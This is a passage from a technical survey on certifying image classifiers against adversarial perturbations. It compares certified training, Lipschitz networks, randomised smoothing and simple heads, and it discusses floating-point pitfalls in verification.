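An ordinary network's intervals widen at every layer, and after a few layers they are usually too wide to prove anything. Certified training adjusts the network's weights to improve the bounds. Each training step propagates the whole ball around a training image through the network and computes guaranteed lower bounds on the correct label's lead over each rival. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines interval bound propagation in terms of these leads. The step then changes the weights to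 raise the bounds, much as Andriushchenko and Hein trained trees to minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

This can leave fewer ReLUs unstable, which also speeds up branch and bound. Interval bounds are loose, but according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods are based on them. The drawback is lower accuracy. One small CIFAR-10 network that Maleki and colleagues trained this way classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

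Without such training, certified robustness can vary widely between networks with the same architecture and test accuracy. In January 2026, Le and Cao trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images, stopping each when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then used α,β-CROWN to verify 100 images per network, for up to five minutes each.

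| ℓ∞ budget | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. Le and Cao point out that 28.9 points is larger than any improvement reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks. Seeds might matter less in those papers, which mostly used training or architectures designed for certification, than in Le and Cao's, which used ordinary training. Le and Cao's budgets also lie in a range where the average score drops from 82% to 22% within half a grey level, so networks with slightly different typical radii get very different scores. And because they stopped training each network at a fixed accuracy, some networks may have trained for longer than others.

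They also tested whether a random seed that made a network easier to certify on some images did so on others, by splitting the 100 images into two halves. On MNIST, the correlation between networks' scores on the two halves was at least 0.97, so some networks were consistently easier to certify than others. For a task of finding frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31, though with only 50 images in each half, chance could account for part of the difference. Anyone judging a certificate should therefore ask for results on the deployed network itself, because results for another network with the same design and accuracy may be very different.

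### Networks that cannot magnify a change

Another approach builds the bound into the network. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the composition rule gives a radius directly from the scores. For ordinary layers, the product of the constants greatly overestimates the network's constant, because the change that one layer magnifies most is rarely the one that the next layer magnifies most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they only rotate or reflect their input, which preserves the length of every change, so the product of their constants is exact.

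Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design up to two billion parameters. Their network uses only operations with a constant of 1:

1. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels (the separate feature maps) at each position in the image.
2. Shifts move some of the channels by one position up, down, left or right, so that information spreads between neighbouring positions.
3. An absolute value, applied to three quarters of the channels, makes the network non-linear. It can't increase distances, for the same reason as in the scattering transform.
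4. The last step before classification takes the Euclidean length of each channel over the whole image.

Most image networks spread information with convolutions, which take weighted sums of neighbouring values. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the values and possibly changes their sign. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

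Ordinary gradient steps would soon make the matrices non-orthogonal, so the training program uses a fast approximation to move them along the set of orthogonal matrices. At the end of every epoch (a pass through the training data), it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. This keeps the constant at 1, up to rounding.

To certify an image, the verifier divides the winning label's lead over each rival by the Lipschitz constant of that lead. If the full vector of scores has a constant of 1, the lead between any two scores has a constant of at most √2, so a lead of 1.5 gives an ℓ2 radius of about 1.06. The certificate is deterministic and sound but not complete, and it needs only the scores from a single prediction.

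Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two ℓ2 budgets on ImageNet, and the table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Parameters | Budget | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

They report improvements over earlier Lipschitz networks of 8 points at a budget of 1 and 3 points at 36/255. Their table supports the 8-point gain, as the best earlier result at that budget was 14.2%. At 36/255, however, the table lists an earlier network with 40.7%, so the lead is only half a point. That network had just 86 million parameters, though it was trained with extra images from a generative model.

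These budgets are small for large photographs. A perturbation of 36/255 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by less than a tenth of a grey level.

Still, the result bears on the case for hand-crafted features, because LipNeXt learns its features and has the same Lipschitz constant as the scattering transform. Its clean accuracy of 57.0% is more than three times what scattering features reached on ImageNet with a linear head.

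### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, which gave stump ensembles larger radii, works with any classifier and does not use its internal structure. Here too, p is the probability of the label that the classifier predicts most often under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Averaging over the noise provides the guarantee because it limits how fast p can change as the image moves, however unstable the network is. Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The label stays the same while p is above one half, and Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0, so an attacker has to move the image by at least σ · Φ⁻¹(p) to change the label. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that distance is 0.64.

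Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give a version that also uses the runner-up's probability q:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

This helps when the remaining votes are spread over many labels. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the radius rises from 0.25σ to 0.77σ.

For a deep network, the verifier counts the network's votes over noisy copies of the image and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to compute a statistical lower limit on p, as *RRISE* (2026) explains. The certificate can therefore be wrong, but with at most a chosen probability, usually 0.1% per image. The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is only 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the cap is 3.8σ.

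Hu and colleagues object that an error rate of 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes far more copies. The second objection seems overstated, because with 100,000 copies, reducing the error rate to one in a billion lowers the cap only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

A more serious limitation is the amount of computation required. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so every prediction needs a vote over noisy copies of the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, treat one smoothed prediction as equivalent in computation to classifying 100 noisy copies, and use 10,000 copies to certify an image. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with up to 100,000 copies of each, took more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image.

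*RRISE* avoids the repeated sampling by training a second network to predict the outcome of the vote and calibrating its predictions once to turn them into radii. Such calibration gives a guarantee on average over inputs that resemble the calibration data, but an attacker may choose inputs that don't resemble it.

Larger noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. Denoised smoothing reduces this loss by cleaning each noisy copy before the network classifies it. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the network together count as one classifier. Carlini and colleagues paired a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, with a classifier that had never been trained for robustness.

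The denoiser sometimes misestimates the noise and returns an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for the most harmful noise and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. They prove that the certificate holds if the choice of σ is constant across the certified ball, and they have checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof assistant. The final radius is the smaller of the radius certified for the choice of σ and the radius certified for the label, and the error rates of the two certificates are added together.

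The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at several ℓ2 radii. The figures for DensePure, another method based on diffusion models, are those listed in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
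| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| σ chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| DensePure | – | – | 67.0 | – | 42.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0 | – | 22.4 | – | – |

Choosing σ for each image beat an earlier method of the same kind at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but a fixed σ of 0.5 beat both at those radii. The per-image choice did better than the fixed σ only at 2.0, which is beyond the cap for σ = 0.5.

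DensePure's 67.0% is the best figure found at a radius of 1, and three times LipNeXt's. But DensePure took 36 minutes per image when Emmanouilidis and colleagues timed it, while LipNeXt needs one prediction. Hu and colleagues note that most tests of smoothing use at most 1,000 images because it takes so long, so differences of two or three points between smoothing methods may be due to chance.

### Learned features with a simple head

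Some designs combine the two kinds of classifier by putting a head with a closed formula on top of a feature map. These designs need a proven limit on how far the features can move when the pixels change, which HOG pipelines lack.

*Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) describes a network design that can be certified against adversarial examples. It starts from the observation that many attackers want to cause only one kind of error. A spammer, for example, wants a filter to accept spam but has no reason to make it reject ordinary mail, so only the sensitive class, here spam, needs certificates.

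The classifier applies a simple feature map φ with a known Lipschitz constant, then a network g. The output of g is a convex function of the features because its layers combine ReLUs with nonnegative weights. A positive output means "spam".

A convex function never falls below its tangent plane. At the features φ(x), the verifier can therefore replace g with a linear function that is at most as large everywhere, and use the formula for linear classifiers. Dividing by the Lipschitz constant of φ carries the result back to the input:

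R = g(φ(x)) / ( Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖* )

Suppose a single feature z has the score g(z) = z² − 1. At z = 3, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the score is certified to stay positive if z changes by less than 8/6, or about 1.33. The true distance to the boundary at z = 1 is 2, so the certificate is sound but not complete. If φ has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the certified radius in the input is about 0.67. The method can't certify inputs with a negative score because the tangent gives no upper bound on the score.

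The formula works for any ℓp norm and takes milliseconds to compute, using one forward and one backward pass through the network. The weakness is the network's accuracy. Pfrommer reports that a convex network without a feature map correctly classified only 73.4% of its own training images of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, although some convex network provably classifies all of them correctly.

In principle, φ could be a hand-crafted feature map. A scattering transform has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it wouldn't reduce the radius. HOG with scikit-image's tiny normalisation constant would divide the radius by millions, at least if its Lipschitz constant is bounded by multiplying the bounds for each step.

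In May 2026, Emmanouilidis and colleagues put a simple head on a much more powerful feature map, FARE-4. FARE-4 is an image encoder from the CLIP family, which learns from pictures with captions, and its makers had already trained it to resist attacks. Emmanouilidis and colleagues froze it and trained a few extra layers so that the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud. The head estimates a mean and a covariance matrix for each cloud and picks the class whose cloud fits the new image best, taking into account how common each class is.

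The head's certificate has a closed formula. If all the clouds have the same shape, the radius in the features is m/(2c), where m is the winning class's lead in score and c measures how fast that lead can shrink. For two round clouds of unit width centred at 0 and 4, and an image whose feature is at 1, the squared distances to the centres are 1 and 9. So m is 8, c is 4, and the radius is 1, which is the distance from the feature to the midpoint between the centres. If the clouds have different shapes, the formula has an extra term for the curvature of the boundary.

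This part of the guarantee holds whether or not the features are Gaussian, because it depends only on how the head computes its scores. Emmanouilidis and colleagues also prove that if the true distribution of features is close to the fitted one, certified accuracy can't be much lower than the fitted model predicts. This result helps forecast performance, but individual certificates don't depend on it.

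They convert the radius to pixel space by dividing it by the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image. With a constant of 4, the radius of 1 would shrink to 0.25. In the theorem as printed, the constant multiplies only part of the denominator, which would give 0.4, but in the proof it multiplies the whole denominator.

The larger problem is that they only estimate the constant, without proving a value for it. The method, CLEVER, measures gradients at random points near the image and extrapolates to the largest one. The true constant may be higher, which would make the stated radius too large. CLEVER is more careful than the averaging over random changes that proved misleading for the iCub's network, but it still gives no upper bound on the constant.

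Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 45.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, in under three minutes per image. That would be about twice LipNeXt's figure, but the 45.7% rests on an estimate, so it isn't strictly a certified accuracy. Fitting the Gaussian clouds to features from a network like LipNeXt, whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by design, could avoid the estimate. The head's radius would then hold unchanged for the pixels, though the features might separate the classes less well than FARE-4's.

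## Comparing certified accuracy on the same tests

LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 budget of 1, and robust boosted trees certify 95.9% of handwritten 2s and 6s at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. These figures can't show which kind of classifier gives better guarantees, because the data, norm and budget all differ. A fair comparison keeps all three the same and uses models trained for robustness, since anyone who needs a proof would train for one. It reports clean accuracy beside certified accuracy, because a designer can usually trade some of one for the other. It also reports certified accuracy separately from accuracy under attack, because the first is a lower bound on the share of safe images and the second is an upper bound.

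Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tried 300 settings per method on each test. CROWN-IBP, a training method from 2020, originally reached 71.5% clean and 54.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Better settings raised these to 76.8% and 59.9%.

Many researchers also choose their settings on the test images. In the same study, choosing them on held-out training images instead gave worse results for every method, so published figures for certified networks are probably too high. Andriushchenko and Hein avoided this bias by choosing the settings for their trees on a held-out fifth of the training data.

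### Nearest neighbours against an ordinary network

Wang and colleagues report that a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier was more robust than a small convolutional network. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the nearest-neighbour classifier had an exact robust error of 27.1%. The network's robust error was at least 81.7%, because an attack fooled it that often, and the verifier couldn't certify any images. The gap was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where robust error was 78.3% for nearest neighbours and at least 81.9% for the network. The network misclassified 9.4% of clean Fashion-MNIST images, compared with 23.5% for nearest neighbours.

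A loose verifier explains only part of the MNIST result, since the attack found real adversarial examples. The main cause is the network's ordinary training, which rewards correct answers on the training images but doesn't penalise a decision boundary that passes very close to them. A nearest-neighbour classifier's boundary stays some distance from the training images without any special training, because it always lies halfway between images of different classes.

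Training the network for certification reverses the result. The seven-layer network in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* has a certified accuracy of 98.5% on MNIST at the same perturbation budget, so its robust error is at most 1.5%.

That network learned to match the answers of a "teacher", a network of the same design trained on adversarial examples, while keeping its own interval bounds tight. The teacher withstood AutoAttack on 99.0% of the images, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the ten it tried, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. The paper estimates that the teacher's certified accuracy is near zero, though ten images are too few to show this. But the same thing happened with the teachers for all five combinations of dataset and budget, so training against attacks isn't enough to make a network easy to certify.

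### Results under ℓ∞ budgets

The next table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent, with robust errors converted to certified accuracy. The nearest-neighbour and prototype results are from Wang and colleagues and from Voráček and Hein, and the tree results are from Andriushchenko and Hein. The network results are from the distillation paper, except those for the Fashion-MNIST network, which Andriushchenko and Hein list for comparison.

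| Test | ℓ∞ budget | Classifier | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Nearest neighbour | 96.6 | 72.9 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Nearest neighbour, legal pixel values only | 96.9 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Prototypes, Euclidean distance | 97.3 | 85.8 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Prototypes, ℓ∞ distance | 96.3 | 93.5 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Distilled network | 99.3 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Prototypes, ℓ∞ distance | 96.3 | 80.8 |
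| MNIST | 0.3 | Boosted trees | 97.3 | 87.5 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Distilled network | 98.9 | 94.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Nearest neighbour | 76.5 | 21.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Boosted trees | 85.9 | 76.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Network from 2019 | 85.5 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Distilled network | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Boosted trees | 41.5 | 25.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Distilled network | 53.7 | 35.8 |
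| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8 | 40.4 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks beat the simple models in both columns wherever the table allows a comparison. The trees beat the network on Fashion-MNIST, but that network is old. The table omits the later tree ensembles by Calzavara and colleagues and by Horváth and colleagues because they were tested on two-class tasks.

The first two rows differ mainly because Voráček and Hein require the attacker to keep pixel values within their valid range. The clean accuracies also differ slightly, so the two teams may not have used exactly the same test images.

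SortNet is a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves out CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when comparing the gains from different ways of training ReLU networks, because networks like SortNet do so well on that test.

The networks' lead doesn't depend on distillation. With careful tuning, plain interval training reached certified accuracies of 94.0% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 35.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, almost the same as the distilled network's.

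Certified networks and trees were closer in accuracy in 2019. One network listed by Andriushchenko and Hein matched their trees' clean accuracy on MNIST but had a certified accuracy of only 80.7% at a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best network reached 32.0%, less than seven points above the trees. Andriushchenko and Hein suggested that certified training constrained networks so heavily that the networks did little better than trees that use individual pixels. That still seems partly right for ReLU networks at large budgets, where certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by only about four points since, but SortNet now leads the trees by 15 points.

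### Results under ℓ2 budgets

Prototype classifiers do better when the budget is Euclidean (ℓ2). Voráček and Hein compared the accuracy of theirs with that of five certified networks on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58.

| Classifier | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 97.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| GloRob | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| OrthConv | 98.1 | 75.5 | 61.0 |
| LocLip | 96.3 | 78.2 | 55.8 |
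| BCP | 92.4 | 64.7 | 47.9 |
| CAP | 88.1 | 67.9 | 44.5 |

The prototype classifier has the highest certified accuracy, at 73.0%. But GloRob, OrthConv and LocLip may be just as hard to fool, or harder, because the true share of images on which they can't be fooled could be above 73.0%. BCP and CAP are easier to fool, since attacks brought their accuracy below 73.0%. These networks date from 2022 or earlier, so newer ones might match the prototype classifier's certified accuracy.

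In the same study, randomised smoothing did better than the prototypes at a budget of 1.5 but worse at 2. A network smoothed with noise of σ = 0.5 certified 81.8% of the images at a budget of 1.5, while the prototypes certified 75.5%. At a budget of 2, that network certified none, because the number of noisy copies limits the radius it can certify. With σ = 1, a smoothed network certified 44.9% at a budget of 2, compared with 56.1% for the prototypes.

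Voráček and Hein can also certify one prototype classifier against several kinds of attacker. On MNIST, they certified it on 85.8% of images against all three kinds tested, which had an ℓ1 budget of 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. A network trained for several norms had a certified accuracy of 79.2%, but tests with actual attacks showed only that its true robust accuracy was at most 87.6%.

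Newer networks already cover two of those three budgets. A change with an ℓ2 length of 0.3 cannot alter any pixel by more than 0.3, so an ℓ∞ certificate at 0.3 covers both the ℓ2 budget of 0.3 and the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The distilled network therefore certifies at least 94.0% of MNIST images under both budgets. It has no proof for the ℓ1 budget, which lets an attacker turn one black pixel white.

### A claim that nearest neighbours are more robust

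*On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) compares the nearest neighbour classifier with adversarially trained networks on 135 two-class tasks, one for each pair of classes within CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks' accuracies were measured under attack, so they are only upper bounds on their robust accuracy.

On the CIFAR-10 pairs at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the networks averaged 58.5% with the recommended settings and 73.4% with settings tuned for each pair, while nearest neighbours averaged 58.8%. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, the tuned networks fell to 27.9%, while nearest neighbours fell only to 53.0%. Hagai and Weiss conclude that adversarial training still falls short of the simple nearest-neighbour classifier because it protects a network only against the kind of change used in training.

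The drop in the networks' accuracy is real, since each successful attack is a counterexample. But the two budgets differ more than Hagai and Weiss suggest when they call the perturbations only slightly different. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 allows every change that the ℓ∞ budget does, and also lets an attacker switch three colour values from 0 to 1.

The figures for nearest neighbours are harder to trust. On the MNIST pairs, Hagai and Weiss report 79.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and 85.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 8.4, and they describe their calculation as exact. Every change allowed by the ℓ∞ budget is also allowed by the ℓ2 budget, so robust accuracy on the same images can't be higher under the ℓ2 budget.

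The second figure also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results for zeros and eights. Their attacks on a nearest-neighbour classifier succeeded with an average ℓ2 length of 2.49, which would have been higher if more than 30% of the images had needed a change of at least 8.4. Zeros and eights are only one of the 45 pairs of digits, but the conflict is large enough to cast doubt on the nearest-neighbour figures for CIFAR-10 as well.

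### HOG features and the limit set by clean accuracy

None of these comparisons includes HOG or SIFT. The nearest-neighbour, prototype and tree classifiers in both tables work on raw pixels, so their certificates would apply to a HOG pipeline only with a bound on how much a perturbation of the pixels can change the HOG features.

An attack on a HOG classifier still gives an upper limit on the accuracy that could be certified. Hsain and colleagues tested a linear SVM with HOG features on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 17.7% under an FGSM attack with a stated budget of 8/255. If that budget is right, the SVM's certified accuracy on those images can't exceed 17.7%. The boosted trees had a certified accuracy of 25.3%, and SortNet had 40.4%. The comparison is rough because Hsain and colleagues enlarged the photographs and apparently measured accuracy on training images.

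A model's clean accuracy limits its certified accuracy, even with the best possible verifier. On CIFAR-10, the upper and lower bounds on the trees' robust error were both 74.7%, so a better verifier couldn't certify any more images. Most of that error comes from the 58.5% of clean images that the trees misclassify. If no attack could change any of their correct answers, they would certify 41.5%, barely more than SortNet already does.

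Nearest-neighbour methods have the same problem, as Wang and colleagues expected. Voráček and Hein analysed a prototype classifier that compares raw pixels by Euclidean distance, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.6%.

Exact verification also adds less than it once did. For the distilled network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.4% and certified accuracy was 65.1%, so only about 3% of the images were undecided. The gap was less than one percentage point at 8/255 and at both MNIST budgets.

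### Where a simple model is good enough

Some simple models still have the advantage of efficient exact verification. For stumps under an ℓ∞ budget, and for nearest-prototype classifiers that use Euclidean distance, the verifier either certifies a correctly classified image or produces an adversarial example. This is useful for finding out why a system fails.

Certifying prototype classifiers can also take little computing. Voráček and Hein trained their prototypes in a few hours on a laptop. Computing ℓ∞ lower bounds for all 10,000 MNIST test images took 131 seconds, and exact values took 1.3 seconds per image. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, verifying the CIFAR-10 networks from one training method took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and gave the same set of best trade-offs.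 The datasets and hardware differ, so these times are only roughly comparable. Lipschitz networks avoid long verification times because they need just one prediction per certificate.

The simple models look best when there are few classes and they are easy to tell apart. Andriushchenko and Hein tested boosted trees on pairs of German traffic signs at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where trees could be certified on only a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. In telling roadworks signs from 100 km/h speed limit signs, robustly trained trees had 97.4% clean and 95.3% certified accuracy. Even ordinary trees had 99.1% clean accuracy and were safe on 94.0% of the images. The test included no networks, so it shows that trees can be good enough for such a task, but not that they are better than networks.

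Signs for 30 and 70 km/h, which differ in one digit, were much harder to tell apart. The robust trees misclassified 13.8% of the clean images, and an attacker could cause errors on only another 7.1%, so most of the errors would occur without any attack.

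## Checking the guarantee against the deployed program and the real attacker

The 95.3% certified accuracy of boosted trees on two traffic signs applies to a mathematical function that computes with real numbers, receives exactly the pixel values the proof covers, and is attacked only within a norm ball. A camera system on a road may meet none of these conditions, so an auditor has to check each one.

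### Rounding in the certificate

Computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. A program that computes the radius of a linear classifier rounds it up about as often as down. When it rounds up, the computed radius is slightly larger than the true one, and adversarial examples can lie between the two.

Jin and colleagues designed a search for them. PGD usually misses the shell, which may be no thicker than the thirteenth decimal place. Their rounding search works like this:

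1. Move from the image straight towards the decision boundary by the computed radius.
2. Replace each value of the perturbation with a floating-point number at most two steps away, chosen at random, and repeat this thousands of times.
3. Check whether any of these perturbations changes the label without exceeding the computed radius.

A program also has to compute the length of the perturbation, and may round it down. Jin and colleagues therefore use two threat models. In the weak model, the length computed in ordinary floating point must not exceed the radius. The strong model instead requires a guaranteed upper bound on the true length to be within the radius.

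The search succeeded against about half of random linear classifiers in the weak model and about 5% in the strong one. For linear SVMs on pairs of MNIST digits, it succeeded on up to 23% of images in the weak model and at most 0.16% in the strong one. Jin and colleagues tested a small neural network differently, and only in the weak model. They found an adversarial example for each image, then ran a verifier at exactly the distance between the two. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.8%.

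Most of these errors would hardly matter in practice. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, one SVM image had a computed radius of 333.6087764918925, and the adversarial example lay at a distance of 333.6087764918924. A certificate for a budget of 300 would still be true. An error this small can invalidate a certificate only if the radius almost equals the budget.

No constant can be subtracted from every radius to make the guarantee safe for all models, because the rounding error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose radius was wrong by about 1,000, and found that attacks can succeed even after subtracting 0.1. Subtracting a small percentage would have been enough for that classifier, because its radius was around 10¹⁷, but a percentage fails when large numbers cancel. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic,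 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, although the correct answer is 1.

Interval arithmetic, which SAVer uses to bound the score of an SVM, also repairs the proof. The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value stays between them. If the margin is between 1.99 and 2.01 and the norm of the weights is between 2.99 and 3.01, the smallest possible radius is 1.99/3.01, which the program rounds down to 0.661 and certifies. With this change, the rounding search failed against every random linear classifier in both threat models.

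### Rounding in the classifier

The classifier itself also rounds when it labels an image, so an exact certificate can still be false for the program that runs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier programs for certifying Lipschitz networks were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit, partly because they used a method that can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. To remove errors from the certificate's computation, Tobler, Syeda and Murray built a certifier that uses exact fractions, and they proved its code correct.

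Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, nevertheless found that this certifier issued false certificates because the networks run in 32-bit arithmetic. On normally trained networks, the false certificates were for radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter. A search of ordinary 8-bit images at the usual perturbation budgets found no false certificates.

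The result changed when Murray assumed a dishonest supplier who controls the weights. Such a supplier can add a huge constant inside the network and subtract it later, which doesn't affect the certifier but leaves rounding errors in the scores. The altered MNIST network kept 98.3% accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false, as were at least 7.9% of those for a similar CIFAR-10 network.

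Murray's repair adds a term to the usual condition:

lead > L · ε + E

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the lead between two labels, and E bounds how much rounding can distort that lead, both at the image and anywhere in the ball. The repaired certifier rejected every false certificate in the tests. Certified accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST, but from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding with a 64-bit copy of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%. The tests used modest fully connected networks, so the loss of certified accuracy for a network like LipNeXt is unknown.

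Rounding error is easier to account for in simple heads. A decision tree only compares features with thresholds, which involves no rounding, and a forest that votes only counts whole numbers. Boosted trees add up leaf values, but the rounding error in a sum of a few hundred numbers is easy to bound. HOG features lose part of this advantage because computing them takes square roots, arctangents and divisions, which can all introduce rounding error.

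### The machine that runs the program

The order of additions also affects the result. Computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right gives the correct answer, 1. A graphics card may add numbers in a different order from a processor, or change the order between runs.

Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic covers the deployed network's output if it performs operations in the same order and at the same precision as the deployed program. Otherwise, the output falls outside the computed interval for some inputs. They built networks with 98.1% accuracy on one system and 0.1% on another. Depending on the network, the trigger was a change in precision, hardware, software library or the number of images processed at once. Each of the ten verifier set-ups they tested wrongly certified at least two of these networks.

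Someone has to plant such behaviour deliberately, so these results don't mean that networks nobody has tampered with often fail this way. They matter most to a buyer who gets both a network and its certificate from a supplier. The buyer should run the verifier with the same precision and order of operations as the deployed network, and keep both fixed.

Verifying the program's code directly would avoid the mismatch, but the tools aren't ready. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict 11% of the time, a wrong one 3% of the time, and no usable answer otherwise. The team also points out that common file formats for exchanging networks omit most details of the implementation, so a proof about such a file doesn't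 cover those details.

The proof behind randomised smoothing relies on noisy copies of two similar images being hard to tell apart, but adding noise in floating point leaves traces of the original value in the last digits. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that uses these traces. Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around an input to this classifier, although an adversarial example lay only about 0.8 away. They also give a sound procedure for images with whole-number pixel levels. It takes almost no extra time, and its certificates for the ordinary classifiers they tested were very similar to the usual ones, so there is little reason not to use it.

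### Steps before the classifier

A certificate covers only the steps after the point in the pipeline where the analyst defines the norm ball. In the pipeline that Hsain and colleagues tested, a proof about the SVM alone would not cover the resizing, the greyscale conversion or HOG.

Some of the earlier steps are easy to include. Greyscale conversion takes a weighted average of red, green and blue, so if no colour value changes by more than 4/255, no grey value does either. Enlarging an image from 32 to 64 pixels a side by repeating pixels leaves the ℓ∞ size of a perturbation unchanged, but doubles its ℓ2 length because each pixel becomes four. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for the enlarged image therefore corresponds to a radius of 0.25 for the original.

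Rescaling pixels changes the radius just as rescaling features does. If a program divides pixel values by 0.25, a radius of 0.1 at the network's input is 0.025 in the original pixels.

JPEG compression is harder because it rounds the strength of each wave pattern in a small block of the image to a multiple of some step size. Like hard binning in HOG, this rounding makes the function discontinuous, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. An analyst can still bound the change in the output, because rounding increases the distance between two values by at most one step. But with coarse compression, that step may be larger than the whole perturbation budget.

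The cleanest solution is to treat the preparation as the first layers of the classifier and verify everything together. This is straightforward for resizing and greyscale conversion, which are linear. For HOG, block normalisation in flat parts of an image still makes this difficult.

### Attackers outside the norm ball

Real attackers don't have to keep every pixel close to its original value. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), Hosseini and Poovendran shifted the hue (position on the colour wheel) of all pixels in an image by one amount and the saturation (colourfulness) by another, leaving the value (the largest of red, green and blue) unchanged. The colours changed, but the objects stayed recognisable.

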